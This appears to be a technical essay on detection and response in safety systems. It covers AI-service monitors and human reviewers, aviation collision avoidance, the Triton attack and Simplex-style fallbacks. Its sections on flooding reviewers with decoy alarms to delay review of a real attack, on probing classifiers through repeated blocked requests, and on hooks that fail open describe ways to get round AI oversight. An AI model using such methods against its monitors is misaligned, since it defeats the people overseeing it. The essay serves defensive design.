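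A false warning can use the same words as a real one, so the model can't tell them apart by reading more carefully. It needs other evidence, such as a temperature reading from a motor that is supposedly overheating, or a check on who is speaking. Steinberg and Gal recommend putting such checks outside the language model but did not test any. Checking the speaker could block real warnings, because a robot that listened only to registered voices would ignore a visitor shouting that a child was behind it.

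Few researchers have studied forced stops. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 58 records of attacks on AI-controlled robots and 61 of defences. Only 5 of the attacks directly targeted the robot's movements or availability, while 18 of the defences operated at that last stage. Liu and colleagues warn that relying only on late checks can increase false stops. They want researchers to report how much safer a safeguard makes the robot, how often it intervenes, and whether the robot recovers.

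A stranger may be able to trigger an AI service's safety checks against an honest user. Anthropic explains that the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The user then usually gets an answer from a weaker model, which is tolerable. If the service suspended the user instead, the author of a web page could cause the suspension of a user whose model read the page, or of the user's whole organisation if the service couldn't tell its users apart.

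A service could reduce this risk by recording which document caused the alarm and not counting outside documents against the account. But then a malicious user could put a harmful request in a file and blame somebody else for it. It makes more sense to let outside text trigger only mild, easily reversed responses.

### Flooding the reviewers

The power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's remote staff by accident, but an attacker can overload reviewers at a moment of their choosing. Suppose somebody sends an AI service 600 decoys an hour, each harmless but suspicious enough to raise an alarm, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The decoys take up

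600 × 2 / 60 = 20 reviewer-hours every hour

so 20 people do nothing else. The attacker needs to send only one request every six seconds, which a simple program can do.

Suppose a service has 25 reviewers, each alarm takes two minutes to review, and ordinary alarms take up 10 reviewer-hours every hour. An attacker who triggers 600 more alarms an hour adds 20 reviewer-hours of work, so the team falls behind by 5 reviewer-hours, or 150 alarms, every hour. After four hours there are 600 alarms in the queue, and a new one waits 48 minutes. If the attacker launched a real attack then, nobody would review its alarm for 48 minutes.

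A *rate limit* caps how many alarms from one account reach the reviewers. With a cap of ten an hour, an attacker needs 60 accounts to send them 600 alarms an hour. But the cap may also keep reviewers from seeing a real alarm, and a large business that sends all its customers' requests through one account could reach it through normal use. The service should limit only the human review, so that every alarm still triggers the automatic response, such as the switch to a weaker model.

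*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) combines a rate limit with a Simplex architecture on a small drone. The complex controller sends its motor commands over a separate network that limits the message rate. A monitor checks that the commands keep arriving and that the drone isn't tilting too far from its intended angle. In one test flight, malicious software flooded the channel with messages. The drone flew in widening circles until the monitor cut the channel and switched to the simple safety controller, which steadied it.

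The drone stayed steady because it switched to a safety controller that doesn't depend on the flooded channel; the rate limit alone was not enough. A review team can't cut off its queue in the same way, because the queue also contains the real alarms. Switching also limits the drone to basic flight, so an attacker could end its mission by flooding the channel.

Reviewers can also group similar alarms and treat each group as one case. If the 600 decoys fall into 12 groups and each group takes ten minutes, the work shrinks from 20 reviewer-hours to two. But an attacker can hide a real attack among decoys that resemble it. If a group of 50 contains one real attack and a reviewer opens five alarms at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. Reviewers can improve that chance by opening the highest-scoring alarms in each group first.

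Grouping also helps reviewers avoid counting the same evidence twice. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, the models seemed to treat different false warnings from a single attacker as confirming each other.

A *priority rule* sends the most serious alarms to reviewers first. This protects urgent cases as long as the attacker can't make decoys look urgent, so the rule should depend partly on things that are hard to fake, such as an account's long history. Relying on history puts new customers at a disadvantage. Alarms at the bottom of the list may also never be reviewed. The service could have 20 of its 25 reviewers work down the list while the other five pick alarms at random. Every alarm would then have some chance of being reviewed, and the random picks would show whether the rule was missing serious cases.

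Even a flood of decoys that the team can handle may do lasting damage. Steinberg and Gal warn, without having tested it, that people who receive many false alerts learn to ignore alerts. The attacker could then stop sending decoys and still benefit.

### Why Anthropic charges for some blocked requests

Each time a service blocks a request, the sender learns that the request scored above the threshold. One such answer reveals little, but ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one number from 1,024. A classifier is much more complicated than a number, but an attacker who can test it without limit will gradually learn what it catches.

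If blocked requests are free, attackers can test the safeguards without paying for failed attempts. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt attacks. It doesn't explain how the charge does this, but probably it works because the cost grows with the number of attempts. The charge covers biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced AI models. At a hypothetical two cents per blocked request, 100,000 blocked tests would cost an attacker $2,000, while a researcher wrongly blocked once a week would pay about a dollar a year.

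A government or a criminal group could easily afford $2,000, so the charge mainly deters casual attackers and makes large campaigns easier to see in the billing records. It also makes honest users pay for the company's mistakes, including blocks set off by a document someone else wrote. Refunding users who successfully appeal would be fairer but would give the reviewers more work.

A service can also reveal less in each response. If it tells the user exactly which sentence caused a block, an honest user can rephrase that sentence, but an attacker can also learn from it. A vaguer notice makes both harder. The most extreme version is no notice at all, which Anthropic tried in June 2026.

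### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes page 13, which disclosed an unusual safeguard for requests to help develop advanced language models, for example by designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful without telling the user. Possible methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model.

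Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it did not want to help the developers most willing to break those terms. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Even such small figures could mean a large effect on the organisations concerned. If they sent 1% of all requests, about 3% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they sent only 0.1%, about 30% would.

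The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). According to Understanding AI, critics worried that it would hold back academic research. Jeremy Howard, who heads a non-profit research group, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for the same kind of work. Notifying users wouldn't answer his objection, because it is to the restriction itself.

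Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Its new policy, which Willison quotes, was to send flagged requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, as with biology and cybersecurity, and to give developers a reason for each refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered the company's aim legitimate but its secrecy a serious mistake.

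Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep the safeguard secret. A safeguard that withstands testing by attackers takes time to build, and Anthropic said a narrower, hidden one let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. When it gave up the secrecy, it warned that users might see more of them.

But each hidden false alarm does more harm. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, try another model or complain. Without one, a researcher might spend a week on a bad chip design or conclude that a promising idea doesn't work. Anthropic would also hear about fewer mistakes, because the people affected wouldn't know to report them. In the threshold rule, hiding the response raises *c*, the harm from a false alarm, so the detector needs stronger evidence before it acts. Hidden responses also create doubt far beyond the 0.03%, since anyone in the field who gets a poor answer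 has to wonder whether it was deliberate.

The limits weren't much of a secret, because Anthropic had announced that they existed. A rival laboratory knew to be suspicious and probably had the staff to compare Fable's answers with another model's, but a graduate student working alone might not. Secrecy could therefore have hurt honest users more than the developers it was aimed at.

A better compromise is to keep the detector's rules and threshold secret but tell users when it has changed their answer. Banks do something similar when they decline a payment without explaining their fraud checks. The version that tells users seems to have become workable quickly. By September, Anthropic listed AI development among the three categories with its lowest false-alarm rates, though it has not published the rates. Building a competing model takes months, so hiding the response is harder to justify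 there than in cases where a notice would help somebody cause serious harm within minutes.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers targeted the safety layer of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such plants have a *safety instrumented system*, a set of controllers separate from those that run the process. This system shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers broke into the plant's office network, moved through the network that runs its machinery and reached the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). There they installed malware, now known as Triton, that gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers.

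The United States has charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment alleges that the malware was meant to let the safety system behave unsafely while appearing to work normally. A detector that fails this way is worse than a visibly broken one, because operators keep relying on it.

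The plan failed because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. According to the indictment, there were two emergency shutdowns, which would have been a success for an attacker who only wanted to halt production.

According to the FBI, the attackers later got back into one of the plant's file servers to collect information on how the plant had responded. The plant's records could have shown them how they had been detected. A company should therefore protect its incident reports as carefully as its detectors, even though this makes it harder to share lessons with other plants.

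The malware could not cause an explosion by itself, since a disabled safety system does no harm while the process runs normally. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that people could be hurt if an attacker degraded the process and the safety system at the same time. CISA thought it very likely that somebody had developed a second component to attack the process, but nobody had found one.

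Connecting the two networks makes such a double attack much easier. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into the control network and a 1% chance of breaking into an isolated safety network. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. If the networks are connected, and half of the attackers who break into the control network can go on to the safety network, the chance of both is 5%, fifty times as high. The connection is a common cause of failure, even if the controllers on either side share no hardware or software.

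Schneider Electric, which made the safety controllers, blamed mistakes at the plant. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, a company representative said the safety system was connected to part of the business network and staff had left a physical key on the controller in the position that allows program changes. The company had an interest in blaming its customer, and its product had a flaw, which it fixed in June 2018. But Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security firm Dragos that also mentions the key and a connection to the plant's operations network.

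Plants connect their safety and control networks for ordinary reasons. The Black Hat presentation *TRITON* (2018) lists data exchange, easier maintenance, convenience and lower costs. Schneider Electric reports growing demand to integrate safety and control systems, and warns that every added connection increases the risk.

The controller's own protections could not offset the risk created by the connection. According to CISA, the controller could accept connections only from particular computers, but this did not help once an attacker had taken over the computer engineers used to program it. Later models required a digital signature on new programs, but the signing certificates were stored on that same computer. CISA concluded that the best defence was to keep attackers from reaching the controllers.

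The FBI recommends an isolated network for the safety system, with engineering computers that never connect to anything else, and an alarm whenever the key is in the programming position. If other systems need data from the safety controllers, it recommends a *unidirectional gateway*, which lets data out but nothing in. Operators still receive the alarms, but an intruder on their network can't send commands back. The drawback is that engineers have to make every change on site and scan any drive they bring.

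A one-way link would also rule out some useful designs. In Synergistic Simplex, the scheme for driverless cars, the safety layer could still send its constraints but could no longer receive lane positions, so the car might again brake for harmless objects in the next lane.

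## Choosing the warning and the action together

Plants such as the one hit by Triton keep the safety system apart from everything else. Aviation engineers have gone the other way with one pair of decisions. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, first decides whether another aircraft is a threat and then what the pilots should do about it. Its successor, ACAS X, settles both questions in a single calculation. Engineers have run the two systems through the same simulated encounters, so aviation offers an unusually direct comparison. (Research on AI control likewise judges a monitor together with the action taken on its alarms.)

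Both systems produce two kinds of message. A *traffic advisory* is only a warning. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the pilots look for the other aircraft. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction, such as "Climb, climb", and pilots must follow it at once.

### How TCAS decides

TCAS first determines whether there is a hazard, then whether the pilots should climb or descend, and then at what rate (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, 2010).

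1. **Hazard.** TCAS divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing. Aircraft three nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots, for example, have 30 seconds left. TCAS declares a threat if a slightly shortened version of this time is below a threshold and the aircraft are also too close in altitude, or soon will be.
2. **Direction.** TCAS projects the result of a climb and of a descent. It assumes that the pilots take five seconds to respond and that the other aircraft keeps its current vertical speed. It prefers the direction that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude, provided this gives enough separation.
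3. **Rate.** TCAS selects the mildest instruction in that direction that still gives enough separation. Sometimes this is only a limit, such as "do not climb".

TCAS keeps checking after it issues an instruction, and it can strengthen or reverse that instruction. But it declares a threat without calculating how well an instruction would work now or a few seconds later. The exception is a rule that sometimes delays the first instruction to avoid crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

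Aircraft don't always fly in straight lines, so TCAS aims for more vertical separation than the 100 feet that counts as a near-collision. This margin makes it safer but also produces many unnecessary instructions.

### How ACAS X decides

ACAS X looks up its decision in a table that engineers computed in advance by modeling an encounter as a *Markov decision process*. Such a process resembles the Markov chain that predicted an agent's violations, except that the system also chooses an action at each step, and the action changes the probabilities of what happens next.

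Kochenderfer and colleagues built an early prototype for a simplified encounter. Five things describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the time until the aircraft are closest, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and whether the pilots have an instruction and how soon they will respond to it. The system can order a climb, order a descent or do nothing. A near-collision costs 1 and an instruction costs 0.1, a value the researchers chose arbitrarily. The lowest expected cost from a situation s is

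J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ one second later. The sum over all the situations that could follow gives the average future cost. The computer can work backwards to every earlier situation from the moment the aircraft are closest, when the cost is known. Doing nothing is one of the actions, so the same comparison determines both whether to issue an instruction and which one.

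Suppose another aircraft is climbing towards an airliner from below, and each second there is a 20% chance that it levels off and the danger passes. (Apart from the two costs, these numbers are invented.) Ordering the airliner to climb early in the encounter would leave a 1% chance of a near-collision, so the expected cost is 0.1 for the order plus 0.01 for the remaining risk, or 0.11. Giving the order a second later would leave a 1.2% chance, but the order would be needed only 80% of the time. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.012), or about 0.09, so the system waits.

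Later in the encounter, ordering the climb immediately would leave a 5% chance of a near-collision, and ordering it a second later would leave a 15% chance. The expected loss is 0.15 for acting now and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for waiting, so the system orders the climb. The two moments differ in how much a second's delay would weaken the response, not in the chance that the other aircraft levels off in the next second.

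The prototype's table covers about 2.1 million situations (21⁴ × 11), with 21 values for each of the first four quantities and 11 for the last. For situations between these, the system averages the nearest entries.

ACAS X also accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are. Its surveillance software passes on a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a weight, and the system picks the action with the lowest average penalty across them. TCAS passes on only a single best estimate. Surveillance is still a separate component in ACAS X, which lets engineers plug in different sensors.

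### The 2013 comparison

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) compared the two systems in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*. They did this at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing ACAS X for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. To compare the systems' safety, they generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of American radar data. They measured the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

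The risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, so for every 1,000 near-collisions with neither system, there would be about 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X also caused half as many near-collisions as TCAS did by moving an aircraft out of a safe path.

To measure disruption, the researchers replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. ACAS X issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts, which are instructions to climb or descend rather than level off or stay on the present path. The abstract and a summary table give a 59% reduction in all alerts, but the main text gives 50%.

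More than 9,200 times in the recorded encounters, TCAS began with a strong instruction and then weakened it. ACAS X weakened a climb or descent to a level-off only 14 times. It usually began with the mildest instruction that seemed safe, so it had to strengthen instructions 6% more often than TCAS.

The alert figures may make ACAS X look better than it is. The recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS instructions, so they probably leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would have issued one. The researchers also tuned and tested the system on the same recordings. Later FAA studies, which the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites, found that the airliner version, ACAS Xa, reduced alerts by 65% but improved safety by only 20%.

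### How much comes from choosing jointly?

ACAS X differs from TCAS in several ways. It considers many possible positions instead of one, allows for other aircraft changing course, and models variation in how pilots respond. It also went through nine rounds of tuning in fifteen months. Any of these differences could have produced part of the gain, so the 2013 comparison can't show how much came from choosing the alarm and the action together.

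Isolating that effect requires a comparison with a system that has the same knowledge but chooses the warning and the action separately. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested such systems in their simplified encounter. The simplest used the same model of aircraft motion to estimate the probability of a near-collision. When that probability passed a threshold, the system issued the instruction with the lowest risk.

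Kochenderfer and colleagues prove that the joint calculation, if solved exactly, gives the lowest possible rate of near-collisions for its rate of alerts. They also construct a case in which a threshold rule does worse. A climb now might fail, but a climb at the next step is certain to work. The threshold rule issues an immediate climb instruction because a collision is certain without any instruction, while the joint calculation delays the instruction until the next step.

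In the simulations, however, the threshold rules sometimes did better. When random motion was lowest, the joint calculation never got the near-collision rate below 0.6%, while the threshold rules reached zero if they issued enough instructions. The researchers attribute this mainly to the table, which covers only a grid of situations and so gives an approximate solution. In at least some settings, then, the advantage of joint choice was small enough for a coarse grid to cancel it out.

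The prototype was less safe than TCAS when Kochenderfer and colleagues tested both on a more realistic set of 500,000 encounters. It issued instructions in only 13.1% of them, compared with 51.1% for TCAS, but its risk ratio was 13.6%, compared with 5.5%. (The 2013 study used different encounters, so its risk ratios can't be compared with these.) A smaller penalty for alerts would have made the prototype safer, but it was also limited because it could order only a climb or a descent and could never change an instruction.

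In one of these encounters, the other aircraft was climbing and the prototype ordered a descent, which was reasonable at the time. The other aircraft then levelled off, and the descent led to a near-collision. TCAS also ordered a descent, but it strengthened the order as the encounter developed, and the aircraft crossed safely. TCAS has a simpler way of choosing actions, but it did better here because it had more actions available.

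### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

About 20 seconds before the impact, the jet's TCAS gave the alert "Traffic, traffic". It gave no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS switches off all instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, and the jet was already at about 450 feet.

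The airline had trained its pilots to look for the other aircraft after a warning but not to manoeuvre on the warning alone. The spoken warning didn't include the helicopter's position, and the crew were busy turning towards the runway in the dark. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. By that estimate, the crew had seven or eight seconds to find the helicopter against the city lights in time to avoid it. They saw it about one second before the collision.

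The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but could not prevent the collision, partly because of the altitude cutoff. This is a hand-off failure, because the system detected the danger and the crew were able to act, but the alarm did not specify an action. The NTSB considered the limits of the alerting systems a contributing factor but put most of the blame elsewhere. It found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and that air traffic control relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also blamed the helicopter crew for failing to keep clear of the jet after telling the controller that they could see it.

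The helicopter had no built-in collision avoidance system. Its pilots had tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the impact. But their helmets couldn't receive sound from the tablets, and Army pilots didn't usually watch the screens while flying low along that route.

### Why there was no instruction

In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) describes the cutoff as a trade-off to limit nuisance alerts. When engineers set it, equipment on other aircraft could not report whether they were in the air, so an aircraft waiting to take off could trigger an instruction to one that was landing. Newer equipment can report this, but nobody lowered the cutoff.

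ACAS Xa has the same cutoff. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, its designers kept the cutoff so that the new system would be compatible with what crews had learned on TCAS. Near the ground, a fixed rule therefore overrides the joint calculation. In the Washington collision, ACAS Xa would have warned the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did, but it would not have given them an instruction either.

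Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB, with at least 100 runs for each arrangement of equipment. The table compares three changes with the TCAS rules in force at the time.

| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near-collision |
|---|---|
| The jet keeps TCAS, but with instructions down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| The jet has ACAS Xa, with instructions down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
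| The helicopter has ACAS Xr, a version still in development; the jet's cutoff stays the same | More than 50% |

Most of the benefit came from allowing the instruction, since the old system with a lower cutoff already removed about two-thirds of the risk. The simulated pilots ignored warnings and obeyed every instruction, so ACAS Xa with its current cutoff could not have reduced the risk.

These simulations cover only one encounter, in which an instruction was clearly needed. They don't show how often a lower cutoff would make a landing aircraft climb to avoid another that posed no danger. The Air Current also reports doubts about whether airliners could always climb or descend fast enough at low altitude, and concerns about crews moving between aircraft with different cutoffs.

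### How often pilots comply

Real pilots don't obey every instruction. According to The Air Current, the FAA said in 2025 that 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend, and that compliance drops significantly closer to the ground. If an ignored instruction does no good, 65% compliance would lower a 90% reduction in risk to about 59%. The benefit would presumably be even smaller at 300 feet.

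Compliance may also depend on how often pilots get nuisance alerts. Nobody has a definitive explanation for the low figures, but The Air Current cites studies in which pilots became more likely to respond when there were fewer nuisance alerts. If ACAS X does cut nuisance alerts, pilots may follow it more often than they follow TCAS, and a simulation that assumes the same compliance for both systems would underestimate its benefit. A table computed from the way pilots respond to TCAS could also be out of date soon after airlines adopt ACAS X, and engineers would have to measure compliance again and recompute the table.

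### What the NTSB recommends

The NTSB wants the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and to have airlines retrofit their existing aircraft. It asks the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa can safely issue warnings and instructions at lower altitudes and, if so, to require the change. It also wants spoken warnings to give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and to say whether it is climbing or descending. Pilots would then know where to look before checking a screen. Helicopters near the busiest airports would have to carry ACAS Xr once its standard is ready.

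No airline was using ACAS Xa when the NTSB reported in January 2026, although the industry had completed the standard in 2018. European regulators did not accept it until 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they couldn't certify there. Cost is another obstacle. According to The Air Current, systems like ACAS X cost at least ten times as much as those that only show traffic or give warnings. Pilots have to obey the instructions ACAS X gives, so manufacturers must certify the equipment to a higher standard.

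### The price of joint design

A joint calculation works well only if its penalties are set well. The first version of ACAS X in the 2013 study reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The computer had minimised the penalties it was given, but the penalty for reversing was too low. Holland and colleagues raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. The final version reversed its instructions about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

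An infinite penalty rules out a second reversal even if it is the only way to avoid a collision. The engineers accepted this because pilots find reversals confusing. That is a reasonable judgement, but it isn't a measurement of harm. They adjusted the penalties until the system behaved as they wanted. "Optimal" therefore means only that the table is the best one for the chosen penalties, which people could still dispute.

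The calculation also depends on its model of the response. The 2010 prototype assumed that pilots always take five seconds to react. Under that assumption, an instruction issued when the aircraft were only a few seconds apart would add a penalty without changing the outcome, so the prototype issued none. But if some pilots react in two seconds, the table withholds an instruction that might have saved them. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the prototype would issue instructions later in an encounter if the model allowed for faster reactions.

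A table of millions of entries is also harder to inspect by hand than a set of rules. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may not be able to understand the logic directly, so engineers also need confidence in the method that produced it. The table therefore loses some of the advantage of a small checker that engineers can verify separately. Holland and colleagues partly compensated by plotting the table's decisions for typical encounters and examining hundreds of simulated encounters individually. They found the ten reversals this way, but they could not look at every case.

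TCAS is not easy to inspect either. Engineers have lost the justification for some of its rules, and a change to one part can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. The ACAS X team produced nine versions in fifteen months, although none had to pass certification.

Engineers can compute a new table quickly, but they have to test the whole system again whenever the response changes. With a table made for aircraft that climb quickly, the system would issue some instructions too late for aircraft that climb more slowly. ACAS X therefore comes in several versions, including one for helicopters, because few helicopters can climb fast enough to follow TCAS instructions.

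## Designing and testing the whole chain

ACAS X needed one team with a model of both the danger and the response. Many designers can't work that way because they buy the detector from one company and send its alarms to another. They can still make detection and response work together by writing down what each requires from the other, checking the fallback while the system runs, deciding in advance what it means when the detector sends nothing, and testing the whole chain together.

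### Contracts between components

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component requires from the rest of the system and what it guarantees when those requirements are met. If component A keeps the system safe whenever some condition holds, and component B guarantees that condition, then A and B together keep the system safe. Engineers can check A without studying how B works.

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) applied this to a simulated rover that visits a list of targets and must never run out of power. The rover has no map, so it can be sure of reaching a power station only by retracing its path to the last one it passed. A planning component picks the destination and watches the battery, and a navigation component steers. Each component is a Simplex system with its own pair of controllers.

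The planner promises that the battery always holds enough energy for the way back. To keep that promise, it assumes that the way back costs no more than the way out, plus a margin for errors. Navigation guarantees this whenever the planner is in recharge mode. The planner therefore orders a return when the battery charge B meets the condition

B ≤ E_step + E_undo + E_turn + (1 + ε) × E_out

Here E_step is the most energy the rover could use before the planner's next check, E_undo is the energy needed to reverse that step, E_turn is the energy needed to turn round, E_out is the energy used since the last station, and ε is the margin. The first three add up to about 5.6 units of a battery that holds 100. In one run the rover turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07. The researchers had set ε to zero because the simulated rover made no errors. If the return had used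 1% more energy, the rover would have run out before reaching the station.

Navigation's ordinary controller guarantees nothing about energy, so the planner's alarm would be useless if navigation kept using that controller. A dedicated signal forces both components to switch together, which Phan and colleagues call *coordinated switching*. Contracts also save work, because without them engineers might have to analyse every combination of controllers, and ten pairs have 1,024 combinations.

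The proof depends on fifteen assumptions about the rover and its surroundings, including that the rover can stop instantly and that obstacles never move. The contract states these assumptions explicitly, so people can challenge them, but it doesn't guarantee that they hold.

### SOTER and the late rescue

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built similar guarantees into a programming language for robots. The programmer supplies an unverified controller, a safe controller and a definition of safety, and the compiler generates the decision module. The main conditions are that

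- both controllers run at least once in every checking period;
- the safe controller, starting from any safe state, keeps the robot safe indefinitely and eventually brings it well clear of danger;
- the unverified controller gets control back only in states from which nothing it does could cause harm within two checking periods.

The module checks two periods ahead, so the safe controller can run at least once before any harm occurs. If several modules each meet the conditions, and no two control the same output, all their guarantees hold at the same time.

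Desai and colleagues tested the language on a drone that patrolled a simulated city for 104 hours. Safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, and unverified controllers still flew the drone more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough after the decision module ordered the switch. About a quarter of these emergencies (34 of 143) ended in a crash even though the alarm was correct and the fallback was sound.

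The proof was correct, but it assumed that programs run on schedule, which the operating system in the tests didn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which does guarantee it, would prevent the crashes. They left that to future work, along with coordinated switching, so a module in SOTER can't yet require another to switch with it.

### A contract for an AI agent's monitor

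Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints, and a monitor checks each action the agent proposes. A short contract might read:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the alarm | The action would pay money, delete records or send out customer data, and the monitor estimates at least a 5% chance that nobody authorised it. The alarm includes the action, the reason and the monitor's version. |
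| Maximum delay | The monitor answers within two seconds, and the action waits until then. |
| Unit of action | One action in one conversation. An alarm alone is not grounds for suspending a customer's account. |
| Default on silence | Actions that only read data go ahead, and the software logs them. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages wait. |
| Owner | The duty manager, who approves or refuses within 15 minutes. After that, the software cancels the action and tells the customer. |

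The contract also needs to state its assumptions. The monitor must receive the whole action, including the bank details, and the software that runs the agent must be able to hold the action back whatever the agent does. If each alarm takes the manager three minutes, the manager can handle at most 20 an hour, so the contract should specify who helps when there are more.

The 5% figure is the weakest part of the contract. An engineer can prove that a rover has enough charge if certain assumptions hold, but can only estimate how often an AI monitor is right. That estimate goes out of date as customers, attackers and the model change, so the contract should also make someone responsible for measuring it again.

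### Checking the rescue before relying on it

A Simplex system needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance, which is hard to provide for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking each rescue plan while the machine is running. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.)

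1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller works out a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state that will stay safe.
3. The decision module simulates the plan.
4. If the plan passes, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next step of the last plan that passed.

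The machine therefore always has a rescue plan that has passed the check, even if both controllers are faulty. It needs one such plan before it starts. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so in one experiment the first stored plan had each aircraft fly in circles indefinitely.

That experiment simulated F-16s flying towards each other from around a large circle. The backup controller used neural networks intended for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near-collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a separation limit of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. Black-Box Simplex can also intervene less than the networks alone. With four aircraft, the networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart by sending them far out of their way, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet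 apart.

The check is only as good as the model used in the simulation, and it has to be fast. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run at less than four times real time, so the two seconds between decisions would be enough to check only about seven seconds of flight, unless several processors shared the work. A slow check doesn't endanger the aircraft, because they follow the stored plan, but it delays their mission.

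Software agents could use the same idea. Before an agent deletes a folder, the software that runs it could confirm that a backup exists and test it by restoring one file. Some of the remedies GPT-5 wrote for AIR, such as restoring a deleted file, might have failed that check before anyone relied on them.

### When the monitor goes silent

When the check on an action is unavailable, a system that *fails closed* blocks the action, and one that *fails open* allows it. The better choice depends on what the system is doing.

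A robot arm that loses contact with its monitor can usually stop safely, provided it doesn't let go of what it is holding. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends equipment that moves to its safe position when it loses its signal or power, such as a valve held open by power and closed by a spring. Spring-loaded brakes can clamp an arm's joints in the same way. But some safe states need a continuous supply of energy, as with emergency cooling in a chemical plant or a gripper that needs compressed air to hold a bottle. HSE counts those supplies as part of the safety system, so they need their own reserves.

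An aircraft has to keep flying, so its default must be something it can do in the air. If an airliner's collision warning system fails, the crew fly on and rely on air traffic control and their own eyes. In that respect the aircraft fails open, and the crew need to know the warnings have stopped.

Coding agents often fail open, even though they can wait for hours without harm. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, lets a company run its own script, called a hook, before each action. If the script ends with code 2, Codex blocks the action. If it ends with code 1, Codex treats the script as broken, logs an error and carries out the action anyway. According to *Hook Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026), the default rests on the assumption that people would rather have a working agent with a broken hook than a stuck one.

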